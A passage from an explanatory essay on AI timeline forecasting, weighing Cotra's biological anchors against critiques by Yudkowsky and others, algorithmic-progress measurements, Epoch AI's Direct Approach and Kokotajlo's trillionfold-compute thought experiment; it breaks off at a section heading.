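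How much the date moves depends on whether the speed-up from AI's help keeps growing. At 12-fold growth a year, effective compute takes 3.7 years to cross Davidson's most likely gap of four orders of magnitude. If progress is 1.7 times faster throughout, it takes 2.2 years. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year requires the acceleration to compound. One calculation by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI's help made progress 1.2 times faster in May and 1.7 times faster in November. That would be a steep rise, but it rests on two uncertain figures for a single company, so it is weak evidence that the speed-up will keep growing.

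## Is a comparison with biology any guide to when AI will arrive?

Correcting Cotra's growth rates can move her date by decades, but it leaves her starting point alone. She assumed that the computation in a brain is a clue to the computation an AI will need. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was where she went wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he treats her report as the latest in a line of forecasts, going back to Moravec's, that make the same mistake with different quantities. The essay is a very long imaginary dialogue, but its main argument can be set out in five steps:

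1. The date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much hardware AI requires at each level of knowledge.
2. People can graph the growth of hardware. Nobody can graph the growth of knowledge, and nobody knows how much hardware each level of knowledge calls for.
3. Brains and evolution show how much computation nature used with nature's methods. Engineers will use other methods, so the biological figure reveals almost nothing about the two unknowns.
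4. Ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin a forecast.
5. So a biological estimate can't date the arrival of AI, however carefully somebody calculates it.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with his own joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing the minimum IQ today. He thinks Cotra's training requirement is a guess at a similarly unknown number, and that estimating it in several ways doesn't make it less of a guess.

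The fourth step is too strong. Someone who knows that the training requirement lies between 10²⁵ and 10⁴¹ FLOP can at least give a wide range of dates. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third step, and on whether biology can supply even a range.

### The 20-watt comparison

Yudkowsky argues that if matching the brain's computation were a valid guide to when AI will arrive, matching its power use would be one too. Engineers have been able to supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts for decades, and nobody thinks that ability determines when AI will arrive. He thinks the inference from power looks sillier only because people know that brains use energy to pump ions in and out of cells, while chips use it to switch currents. If people knew as much about how brains and future AIs use computation, he argues, they would see that the inference from computation is just as bad.

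Karnofsky (2021), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if power behaved the way computation does. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, not counting waste. It would need to have shown insect-like abilities when it used roughly as much power as an insect, and to be getting good at vision and speech just as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of a brain's. There would also have to be no better measure, and he thought computation was a better one because extra power is mainly used to do more computation.

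Karnofsky is right that computation matters in a way that power does not. Scaling laws show that a model's loss falls steadily as training compute grows. But no scaling law shows that human ability appears at the brain's level of computation, so the 20-watt comparison is still a fair objection to assuming that it does.

### A bound or a best guess?

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had misread Cotra as assuming that developers would build transformative AI by training a brain-sized network. She had estimated when they could afford to do so, and reasoned that by then somebody would probably have built it that way or more cheaply. On this reading, the anchors give a soft upper limit on the date, and a new method could only make it earlier.

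Cotra's text only partly supports him. She thought her date could be wrong in either direction, and she concluded that readers should take it as "a rough central estimate", so Yudkowsky was entitled to criticise it as one.

He also doubted the upper limit, which holds only if the compute-intensive method would work. He suspected that the loss of a brain-sized model with GPT-3's exact design would stop falling not far below GPT-3's. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender, given enough compute and decades for further innovation.

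Nobody has trained a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, so Yudkowsky's guess about the exact design is untested. But GPT-3's successors have kept improving. The loss of OpenAI's models was still falling in 2026, and the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their developers changed the training considerably, most obviously by adding reinforcement learning. Karnofsky had allowed for this sort of innovation, so events so far support his view on this point.

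### Too high, or merely useless?

Yudkowsky also claims that biological estimates of the computation needed are predictably too high. He reasons that knowledge accumulates and is rarely lost, and that developers are always looking for ways to reach the next result with less computation. He recalls somebody arguing in about 2006 that AI was far off because evolution had needed around 10⁴³ operations. He thought the figure absurd even then, before he or most other people knew which more efficient method would replace artificial evolution. That method was gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, and by his reckoning it lowered the estimate by ten orders of magnitude.

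He suggests that anyone who insists on biological anchors should use two, the computation done by all of evolution and that done by a single brain. As researchers learn more, the computation needed for transformative AI falls from the first towards the second, at a speed that can't be predicted.

Yudkowsky doesn't regard the computation done by a single brain as the minimum an AI would need either. Few neurons fire more than about 200 times a second, so the brain can take at most about 100 sequential steps to recognise something at a glance. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, and a fast sequential machine can simulate a slow parallel one, though the reverse is not generally true. He was therefore sure that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that needs fewer operations per second than a brain.

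The commenter jacob_cannell objected that biology is close to the physical limits on energy per elementary operation. Others answered that efficiency per operation is different from efficiency at a whole task. A calculator may use more energy per transistor switch than a brain uses per spike, but it multiplies two numbers with far less total energy because it needs far fewer steps.

If a biological estimate carries no information about the compute required, nobody can know that it is too high. Yudkowsky gives this objection to the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy, and admits that it has some force. He replies that the estimate gives very little information about the date, and that he believes on other grounds that 2050 is too late. Moravec's estimate of 10¹³ operations a second shows why the distinction matters. A designer with perfect knowledge might need fewer, but researchers,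 whose knowledge is imperfect, passed that speed long ago without getting human-level AI.

He also rejects the idea that an uncertain person should lean towards 2050 by default, because the fact that a forecast may be wrong does not show which way to move it. The argument for leaning that way is that an early, narrow forecast is a confident one, so anybody who might be wrong should spread the probability over more years, which makes the median later. But a forecast with a median 50,000 years away spreads the probability more widely still, and it implies about a 99 per cent chance of no AI in the next thousand years, which most people would call wildly overconfident.

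### How much of past progress came from compute?

Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on compute in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thought a good forecast would also include labour and time, but he wanted compute to get the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the human labour devoted to the field had grown by only a few. He also thought that much software progress depends on hardware, because faster computers allow more experiments and make it worth developing methods that need a lot of compute.

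Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that extra compute could have replaced new ideas. She asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let traditional game-searching programs match AlphaGo, or let chatbots in the style of the 1960s program Eliza compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu proposed an answer that fits both views, in which each method keeps improving over a limited range of compute. Within the old method's range, a new method may be only slightly better, but beyond that range the old one stops improving while the new one continues.

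In chess, whether hardware or software contributed more to progress depends on the level of play being compared. Paul Christiano compared a modern program with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern software needs about 50 times less compute to play at Fritz's level, while modern hardware makes the same amount of compute more than 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware contributed more by that standard. At the 2015 level of play, software looks far more important, because in practice nobody can scale the old program up that far.

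### Could older methods have matched GPT-2?

Yudkowsky proposed a similar check on Cotra's assumption that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years. If that had been true in the past, he wrote, someone using only methods from 2017 or earlier could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. Someone using 2006 methods could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He clearly thought neither was possible.

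Cotra replied that her requirement for a given year allows a well-funded team two to five years of work. A team that started before 2017 could have invented new methods in that time, so her view did not depend on the old ones being enough. She thought such a team could have matched the early GPT models a couple of years sooner with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years sooner with significantly more. Her answer is consistent, but it makes her assumption very hard to check, because nobody can observe what a team with an unlimited budget would have done in 2015. Yudkowsky's version is easier to test, because researchers can train old and new designs side by side.

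Before 2017, strong language models were often LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, compares the tokens in a passage with one another directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both kinds on the same collection of web text, in sizes from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. They assumed that no model could get the loss below 1.9 and fitted curves to the remainder, with C as the training compute in FLOP:

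**transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)**

**LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)**

A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows. A transformer needs less compute to reach the same loss as a given LSTM, and the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows by a factor of about 1.9 each time the LSTM's compute goes up tenfold.

| Compute used to train the LSTM | How many times less a transformer needs | Basis |
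|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁶ FLOP | 8 | Measured |
| About 10¹⁸ FLOP | 29 | Measured |
| Typical of notable models in 2017 | About 77 | Extrapolated |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023 | 352 | Extrapolated, for an early type of transformer |

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the largest transformer in this experiment, so an LSTM would probably need well over 29 times GPT-2's compute to match it. Other estimates of the transformer's advantage vary, but all are far above two. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of 230 models, estimates a factor of about seven but says this could be too low. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives a factor of more than 50 and also finds that the advantage depends on having enough compute. Yudkowsky was right that old methods could not have matched GPT-2 with only twice the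 compute.

After the transformer arrived, however, progress looks much more like Cotra's assumption. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, dividing compute better between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Other improvements had cut it by a further factor of 2.6. Together they make a roughly tenfold gain in six years, which means the compute needed halved every 1.8 years. This leaves out better training data (up to a threefold gain) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.7-fold), because those estimates were so uncertain. Including both at full value would shorten the halving time to about a year.

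Another improvement was mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model to process each token. Yudkowsky had given it as an example of a modest advance that might upset Cotra's calculation, though he said he didn't expect it to succeed. Many leading developers have since adopted it. But the published estimates that Gundlach and colleagues rely on suggest that it cuts the compute needed by only about half, so by itself it had little effect on Cotra's calculation.

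The experiment also gives Shulman some support. Nobody with a 2012 budget could have seen or used most of the transformer's advantage at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from developers spending more on compute and so getting more out of the same few discoveries.

This is a problem for long-range forecasts, because the value of the next big discovery would also depend on scale. Suppose a future design improves on the transformer by as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. If the fitted curves held up to Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, that design alone would reduce the requirement about a millionfold, whereas she allowed a thousandfold reduction for all algorithmic progress by 2100. The millionfold figure is only an illustration, since the curves are based on runs about sixteen orders of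 magnitude smaller. Even the extrapolation to 2023 depends heavily on the fitted exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, their estimate of the total gain since the LSTM went from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 36,000-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, since few people have tried to scale them up.

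### A test on honeybees

Comparisons with animals can also test the third step of Yudkowsky's argument. A commenter called ESRogs thought people could estimate the ratio between the computation machines and brains need by comparing the two on the same tasks. An intern at Open Philanthropy had tried this with honeybees earlier in 2021.

The bees' results came from an older experiment in which biologists trained bees to fly through a maze. Each bee saw a sample picture and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. For three days the bees practised finding the picture identical to the sample, and each made about 80 rewarded visits. The biologists then showed them new pictures that matched the sample only in kind, such as a different landscape or another star-shaped flower. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from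 guessing.

For comparison, the intern chose a neural network that classifies small pictures after seeing one example of each category. With five categories, it was right 73 per cent of the time, and the intern estimated that bees would be right about 55 per cent of the time. To estimate the bees' computation, the intern applied Carlsmith's method to a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses, counted only the third involved in vision and learning, and guessed that a choice takes five seconds.

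**4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP**

The network needed about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, a thousand times less. If the same ratio held between a transformative model and a human brain, Cotra's spreadsheet would give a median date of 2035 instead of 2050. The intern thought the evidence justified moving the median only to about 2045.

The comparison was unfair to the bees. The network only classified pictures, while a bee's brain also has to control flight and find food. Nobody had trained the bees to sort pictures by category, and from where they made their choice, they would have seen the pictures at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels. One reader guessed that a fair comparison would reduce the factor from 1,000 to about 20.

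The intern saw the result as some support for biological anchors, because a factor of a thousand is not much larger than the uncertainty in estimates of the brain's computation. That is generous, given that the discrepancy amounts to 15 years. The ratio also depends enormously on the task. The intern noted that a person adding two numbers uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer does, which is the sort of difference Yudkowsky had in mind. The smaller ratio is probably more relevant, because sorting pictures is closer to what people want from AI than addition is. But both ratios compare the computation used to perform a skill, while biological anchors are meant to estimate the computation needed to acquire it. The bees were much better at learning, needing orders of magnitude fewer examples than the network.

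### Always thirty years away

If biology can't date the arrival of AI, Cotra's answer must have seemed reasonable to so many people for another reason. Yudkowsky's explanation is Platt's law, an observation he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's report did. He suspected that loosely constrained inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had made it possible to reach a psychologically comfortable number.

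Kokotajlo checked Platt's law against past predictions collected by AI Impacts. Matthew Barnett drew the law's line on the graph and thought it fitted well enough for a law made half in jest. Charlie Steiner found the data even halfway decent only from 1994 onwards, when the median prediction was about 35 years ahead. Karnofsky expected that a proper trend line would not match Platt's. Barnett then fitted one in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* and agreed that the match was poor. His line implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put AI more than thirty years away. When he left out predictions of dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the match improved and the median was 25 years. The predictions cluster a few decades ahead, but they vary too widely to support a law.

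Later forecasts fit the law less well. The table includes one by Vernor Vinge, who told a NASA audience in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

| Forecast | Made in | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2028 | 40 |
| Vinge | 1993 | By 2023 | 30 |
| Moravec | 1998 | About 2038 | 40 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | About 2060 | About 40 |
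| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| Davidson | 2023 | 2043 | 20 |
| Crox | 2025 | 2030 | 5 |

These forecasts are a small selection and do not all describe the same event. But if forecasters were only repeating a comfortable number, the last three would be about thirty years away, and they are not. All three come from people who used Cotra's framework or a descendant of it, so the framework did not prevent them from responding to evidence.

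Karnofsky also questioned why agreement with earlier forecasts should count against Cotra. If transformative AI arrives in the next few decades, then "a few decades" was a good answer in 1990 and for some time afterwards. He thought that even a forecast of 2010 to 2020, which is how Yudkowsky presents Moravec's, would look impressive compared with the usual opinion in the 1980s that such AI was not close.

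Christiano asked what Yudkowsky was comparing biological forecasts with, since showing that a method never works requires showing that another would have done better at the time. He thought forecasts like Moravec's had done fairly well against the alternatives, and that Moravec's view was more reasonable than Yudkowsky's own ten years later. Yudkowsky recalls in the essay that in 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself far beyond human level. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, replied that a criticism can be useful even if the critic has no complete alternative method. Christiano accepted this, but still thought "never works" was an overstatement without evidence of how the alternatives had performed.

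Yudkowsky instead advises planning for two years' warning or less. He refused to name a year, and said only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. That may be wise, but it means nobody can score his approach against Cotra's.

### Did the report mislead its funder?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that Open Philanthropy and its intellectual allies, especially in Oxford, had relied on bad estimates to decide what to fund and had promoted them over saner ones. His examples were Cotra's median of 2050 and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that these estimates represented the organisation's outlook, and that his own group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should expect it to base funding decisions roughly on them.

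He invited people with inside knowledge to correct him, but he wanted evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it much more dangerous, had controlled substantial amounts of money before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Disagreement by some staff in private or on the forum was not enough. He also rejected the defence that the organisation had publicly allowed a 10 per cent chance of AI by 2036. He compared this to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers there is a 10 per cent chance of it taking on enough water to sink within a week.

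People he had talked to objected that Cotra's date was never an official position. Karnofsky had made a similar point in 2021, noting that Open Philanthropy had released the report as a draft for comment and had not tried to promote it. A commenter on the forum, who had run a forecasting exercise in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, reported that the eight participants' median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and that the median of those was 2034. Another commenter remembered that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had expected AI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around the organisation generally expected it sooner than the date in Cotra's report.

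The exercise is good evidence that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford, at least on dates. None of these replies shows who decided on grants, which was his question. Karnofsky's earlier statements give Yudkowsky some support on that question. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky, who was helping to run the organisation at the time, called the biological anchors method the biggest influence on his view of likely dates, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. His own median was later than Cotra's. However, Cotra published her revised median of 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT, so at least one prominent person at the organisation had publicly moved a long way towards earlier dates.

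Events have supported Yudkowsky on the growth of knowledge, which he said forecasters could not graph. Cotra underestimated it, which made her date too late, as he had expected. But events have supported Shulman and Karnofsky on the value of compute, since models descended from GPT-3 kept improving as developers spent more on training them. Researchers have also begun to measure algorithmic progress, though their estimates still differ widely. Nobody has measured how much compute transformative AI requires at a given level of knowledge, which is the quantity Cotra used biology to estimate.

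## Can the training requirement be estimated without comparing AI to a brain?

Cotra considered estimating the training requirement without biology, by extending a scaling law to human ability, but dropped the idea because it was unclear which measure of performance to extend. A curve of loss against compute doesn't show where a model becomes as good as a scientist. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to find that point. They estimated how much text a model could write before an expert could tell it from human writing, and used that length as a guide to the work the model could do in a person's place. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls this the Direct Approach.

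### Telling a model from a person

A hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time, knowing that either a human expert or a model wrote it. If the expert would write a certain token next 2 per cent of the time and the model 1 per cent of the time, seeing that token doubles the odds that the author is human. The judge updates the odds after every token and stops when the odds reach a chosen level, such as ten to one.

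How fast the odds move depends on how far the model's loss, L, is above E, the part due to the unpredictability of human text. The difference, L − E, is the average amount by which each token shifts the logarithm of the odds, for a perfect judge who knows exactly how likely each author is to write each word. Real judges miss most of this evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu divided each shift by a constant, the slowdown factor. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, puts the result in a compact form:

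**tokens before the judge decides ≈ s × ln r / (L − E)**

Here s is the slowdown factor, r is the odds at which the judge decides, and ln is the natural logarithm. L and E are in nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If a developer halves L − E, the model can write twice as much before the judge detects it.

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues supplies the link to compute. When a developer divides the training compute C between model size and data in the best way, it gives:

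**L − E ≈ 1070 / C^0.154**

For Chinchilla, L − E is about 0.23. A perfect judge would recognise its writing after about ten tokens, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 500.

### From the length of a paper to a FLOP figure

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scientific papers as the test, because cheap automated research would probably speed up economic growth a great deal. An average paper has 8.4 pages, or roughly 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI's staff had no measurement of the slowdown factor, so they polled one another and got a median of 53. With a judge who decides at ten to one, the calculation is:

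**L − E = 53 × ln 10 / 5,600 ≈ 0.022 nats per token**

**C = (1070 / 0.022)^(1/0.154) ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP**

This is close to Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹, but it is very sensitive to the inputs. Because the exponent is only 0.154, a model needs about three million times more compute to pass for ten times as long, or to pass for the same time against a judge who is ten times sharper.

| Slowdown factor | Compute to pass for one paper (FLOP) | Compute to pass for ten papers (FLOP) |
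|---|---|---|
| 1 (a perfect judge) | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 10⁴⁸ |
| 10 (low end of the poll) | 10³⁵ | 5 × 10⁴¹ |
| 53 (median of the poll) | 3 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10³⁶ |
| 290 (high end of the poll) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10³² |

The poll's low and high ends are its 15th and 85th percentiles. Developers have already passed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without producing transformative AI, so a factor of 290 is too high if the length of one paper is the right test.

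Liu tried to estimate the slowdown factor from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with what a perfect judge should manage against a model with GPT-4's training compute, and got a slowdown of 5 to 14. At a factor of 10, a model would need about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP of training to write a 4,000-word paper that passes for a human's. At GPT-4's prices, that would cost as much as the world produces in 200 years, and Liu concluded that the first AGI will not be a scaled-up GPT.

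The game is weak evidence. It used several bots, and Liu had a compute estimate only for GPT-4. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to be a helpful assistant, which makes its writing less like ordinary human text. A perfect judge would therefore have identified it as a bot sooner than Liu assumed, and the true slowdown would be larger. A reader of Barnett's blog post on the method started from the length of text that ChatGPT could write convincingly, and got a slowdown factor of 25 to 75. This reader's highest figure is 15 times Liu's lowest, a difference that changes the compute requirement by a factor of about 40 million.

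Barnett and Besiroglu suggested an experiment that would settle much of this. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 per cent sure who had written it. The experimenters would reward them for speed and for being right as often as they expected, then compare their speed with that of a perfect judge.

Even so, a single constant may not describe a human reader correctly. In his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) called the approach elegant but found this assumption irritating, since judges who knew they were slow could correct for it. He also thought people interpret some evidence as pointing the wrong way. And a model might write convincingly for a long time and then make one obvious mistake, like the odd hands in some AI-generated pictures.

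### Why the result is an upper bound

The method assumes that a model is as competent as an expert if no judge can tell their work apart. If the model were worse at the task, a good enough judge could use the weakness to identify it. But a competent model can still be distinguishable from an expert. For example, a program can be easy to recognise because it plays Go far better than any person. An imitator also has to learn human authors' stylistic habits and mistakes, which don't help with research. A developer who wants only competence should therefore need no more compute than one who wants a perfect imitation, and may need much less.

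This reasoning works best for a perfect judge, who would catch every flaw. A judge with a slowdown factor of 53 might read a whole paper without noticing that its argument fails. With a perfect judge, the bound on the training requirement is 5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is higher than Cotra's evolution anchor. Assuming a slowdown factor of 53 lowers the bound to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP but makes the guarantee of competence much weaker.

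Epoch AI calls its result a "soft" upper bound and lowers it to get a central estimate. The program counts how many orders of magnitude a requirement is above 10²⁵ FLOP and multiplies that number by 5/7. A bound of 10³⁶ FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude above 10²⁵, becomes about 7 × 10³² FLOP. The fraction is a judgement, based on the view that the bound is probably at most a few orders of magnitude too high if AI continues to be built on models of this type.

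### The median and the date

Barnett and Besiroglu's report shows the requirement as a graph but doesn't state a median. Convergence Analysis, a research group, reran the accompanying program for its explanation of the method, *Now this is forecasting*, and got a median of 10³⁶ FLOP. The group then tried a corrected scaling law, which lowered the median a hundredfold. The correction came from Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI, who had reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a published graph and found that the original formula did not fit it well.

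| Forecast | Median requirement (FLOP) | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2050 |
| Direct Approach program, original scaling law | 10³⁶ | 2054 |
| Direct Approach program, corrected scaling law | 10³⁴ | 2044 |
| Epoch AI's interactive model | not stated | 2029 |

The two methods thus give similar requirements, and similar dates if the bound is left unadjusted. The interactive model's much earlier date comes partly from the 5/7 adjustment. The model also starts with algorithms improving about 2.5-fold a year, whereas Cotra assumed 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold.

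Changes to the interactive model's inputs have moved its date considerably. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives an earlier version's median as 2036. Convergence Analysis found 2033, which became 2057 when it required a model to pass for ten times as long. The version with a median of 2029 gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 10 per cent chance of it arriving after 2084. Epoch AI presents these numbers as the results of extrapolation, not as its authors' overall view.

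Barnett's own estimate was less precise. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the blog post that introduced the method, he put the requirement between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable hard limit. A reader entered the two ends of his range into Davidson's model and got dates of 2029 and 2044. Barnett wrote that the Direct Approach would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that existing models were probably even worse.

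### Does a convincing paper mean good research?

Several readers of Barnett's post doubted that a model with a low enough loss could do research. They argued that an important paper differs from all earlier papers, so a model that matches the statistics of existing papers might only recombine what scientists already know. One reader proposed giving a model only what Newton knew before he found his laws of motion, to see whether it could find them too. Barnett replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long passages, and that GPT-3.5 could already write poems that weren't in its training data.

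His reply has some merit, but the ability to write original poems is weak evidence of the ability to do original science. The length of a finished paper may also be a poor measure of the thinking behind it. A reader pointed out that an equation describing nature can be very short, even though finding it requires keeping many things in mind. Cotra had to guess how much experience one training example needs, and the Direct Approach similarly requires guessing how much text the hardest reasoning in a task spans.

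Scientists also have to run experiments. Barnett assumed that a model that reasons as well as people would quickly change the economy, but he called this assumption "questionable". He also acknowledged that the scaling law came from internet text and that he had no such law for scientific work. A model's average loss could fall because it got better at predicting advertisements, even if it got no better at predicting scientific papers.

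Reinforcement learning makes loss an even poorer guide to capability. It rewards a model for right answers, even if a person would have worded them differently, so it can make a model more capable while making its output easier to tell from a person's. The Direct Approach can't measure that kind of progress.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, and algorithms have become three times more efficient each year since 2022. With a slowdown of 53, the formula implies that the model should pass as human for about 2,300 tokens, less than half the length of an average paper. Yet the best models of 2026 can often do a day's software work. This is consistent with an upper bound, since a model may become competent long before it can imitate people perfectly. But it suggests that the bound is loose for work that developers can reward directly, such as programming.

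Barnett later said, in a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, that after he lowered the bound, his own estimate centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take about three orders of magnitude. The article gave a 47 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2043. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he came to see the remaining failures of language models as engineering problems that large-scale reinforcement learning could solve within years. Ege Erdil, also on the podcast, thought the failures showed a deep lack of agency.

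Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget, without using loss. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a simple power law described the results and extrapolated better than earlier methods. A forecaster using this approach would still have to decide which benchmark score means that an AI could transform the economy.

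### How unpredictable is human text?

The worked example requires a model whose loss is within 0.022 nats per token of E, the floor of the fitted curve, but nobody knows E that precisely. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected it to 1.82, a difference six times the margin the example allows. If the true unpredictability of human text is even 0.03 nats below the floor, a model on that curve will never write a whole paper that passes for human work, however much compute is used to train it.

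Other estimates don't narrow it down. Liu converted 1.69 nats per token into about 0.54 bits per character and compared it with older work. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The best program for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia needs 0.86. Liu thought most of the evidence pointed to about 0.8, but nearly all of these figures are upper limits, because a better guesser or program could lower them.

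Large language models have since done better. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B compresses excerpts from a large collection of varied text to 0.54 bits per byte, or roughly 0.54 bits per character for English. On that collection, a model has already reached the level that, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, no model could reach on their own training text. The formula may still be right for their text, but the floor clearly depends a great deal on which text is used.

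Barnett argued that the fitted floor should approach the true unpredictability of language if the models are flexible enough. He conceded there was reason to doubt this for real models, which can only process a limited length of text at a time.

Data is a further problem. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, 200 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 8B. Kim, Kotha and colleagues point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. They found that, with existing methods, training larger models for longer on the same text eventually makes them worse at predicting new text, though adjusting the method helped.

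### A trillion times more compute

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes a scenario in which a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer in 2016 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a trillion times, faster, with memory and connections to match. DeepMind would then have 10³⁵ FLOP for a project like AlphaStar instead of 10²³. Kokotajlo asked what people could build with this compute by the end of 2020, and how likely it was that any of it would be transformative.

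One of his five answers is OmegaStar, a version of AlphaStar enlarged ten-million-fold to the size of a human brain. Training it on all 30,000 games in an online store, each for as long as AlphaStar trained on StarCraft II, takes about 10³⁴ FLOP. With the rest of the compute, it learns to predict text, pictures and video, and then talks to billions of people.

Another answer starts with "GPT-7", a hypothetical language model with 10¹⁷ parameters. Users write a library of small functions for it, such as breaking a vague question into precise ones or checking a claim against search results. Developers combine these functions into 50,000 different "bureaucracies", in which copies of the model pass work to one another. They run each bureaucracy for 100 million steps, keep the best, vary them, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. This takes about 10³⁵ FLOP if each step is a single token, as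 Kokotajlo assumed. A reader pointed out that a step could take many more tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, the developers could run far fewer bureaucracies or generations within the same total.

In Neuromorph, researchers simulate a brain from a rough scan, fill in the missing details at random, and run it for a simulated year. They search through 100,000 generations of 100,000 such brains for one that learns something useful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a similar search for a worm with 302 neurons would cost about $3, and as far as he knew nobody had produced a working worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each cell individually, while a human brain has to learn most of its wiring. Shah replied that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost only to $300. Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least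 promising of the five, but gave it a better than even chance.

Overall, Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI in this scenario at 90 per cent, and said it would be 99 per cent if he ignored other people's disagreement. This is in effect his probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's distribution gives roughly 50 per cent. He calculated that raising her figure to 80 per cent, with the rest of her model unchanged, would bring her median date forward by about ten years.

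The thought experiment shows where they disagree but does little to settle the question. Kokotajlo describes how much compute each system would use but leaves the reader to imagine what it could do. In the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he admitted that he had not really argued that any of the systems would be transformative. He also came to see how a trillionfold increase in compute might fail to produce transformative AI, and gave about a 20 per cent chance that scaling laws would break down within the first six orders of magnitude.

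Developers have since covered part of that distance. In 2020 terms, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is about six to eight orders of magnitude beyond AlphaStar. Scaling has kept working, as Kokotajlo expected, but the models have not transformed the economy. He thought that if eight orders of magnitude were enough, transformative AI would probably arrive by 2030, so it is a few years too early to judge his view.

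### What takes the brain's place

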